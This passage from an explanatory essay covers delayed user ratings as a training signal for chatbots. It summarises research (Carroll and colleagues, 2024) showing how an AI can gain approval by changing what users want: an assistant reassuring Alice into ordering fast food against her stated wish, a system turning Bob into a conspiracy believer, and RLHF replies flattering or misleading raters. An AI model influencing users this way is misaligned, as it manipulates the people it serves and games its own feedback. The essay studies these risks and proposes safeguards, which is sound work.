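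Recommendation systems offer a compromise. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) predicts both the immediate response to an item and its later effects, then ranks items by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Each *p* is a prediction, such as the chance that the user clicks or returns later, and each *w* is its weight. Suppose item A has a 30 per cent chance of a click and a 10 per cent chance of a return, while item B has chances of 25 and 20 per cent. If a return counts twice as much as a click, item A scores 0.30 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.50 and item B scores 0.25 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.65. The researchers choose weights that improve measures of retention while leaving immediate engagement about the same.

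A chatbot developer could combine predicted first and later ratings in the same way, and check the predictions against new follow-ups for every version of the model. User retention would be a poor substitute for the later rating. In the four-week trial of warm and cool chatbots, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and they might well keep using it.

### Gaining approval by changing the user

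Even accurate later ratings can reward the wrong behaviour if the chatbot has changed what the user wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries satisfies her more than reminding her of her diet, so the assistant soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified at the start.

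A later rating can't reveal the problem, because Alice has no complaint. She knows all the facts about what the assistant did, but her standard has changed. The formulas for foresight and hindsight value use the same preferences, *θ*, before and after the advice.

Carroll and colleagues model a person's preferences as changing over time and depending on what the AI system does. In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob would rate each such step at −100 before he becomes a believer and at +100 afterward. The table gives the total if the system shows him the theories at every step.

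| Whose judgment counts | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Bob as he is when each step happens | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 200 | 300 |

If the system counts Bob's judgment at each moment, influencing him yields a net gain by the third step. If it counts only his final judgment, the gain is immediate, because his original objection is left out of the total. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a "carte blanche" for influence. They think ordinary RLHF creates a similar incentive, since raters judge a reply after it may already have flattered or misled them. Collecting ratings a month later gives a chatbot more time to change people.

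Asking for ratings sooner doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence. A shorter horizon gives a system less time to influence people and benefit from it, but some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click right away, while the user's loss of trust comes later. A system with a longer horizon would learn to avoid clickbait because its training would account for that loss.

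Using only the person's original preferences can reinforce harmful ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie approves of while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It would keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. The researchers compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if it had done nothing, which rules out any action in Bob's case.

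In the shopping simulations, the customer's requirement stayed fixed, so the chatbot couldn't gain by persuading her that she didn't need 8K. A developer can get some of the same protection with real users by asking them, before the chatbot's first reply, what they want and what they don't want to be talked into. After the follow-up, a second person can judge the result against that statement. If this judgment agrees with the user's later rating, the conversation is reasonably safe to train on.

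If a person's first and later judgments disagree, someone should find out why before the later rating is used for training. Alice might have dropped her diet because the assistant kept reassuring her, or because her doctor told her she no longer needed it. Her rating could be the same in both cases, but training on it would reward the assistant for wearing down her resolve only in the first case.
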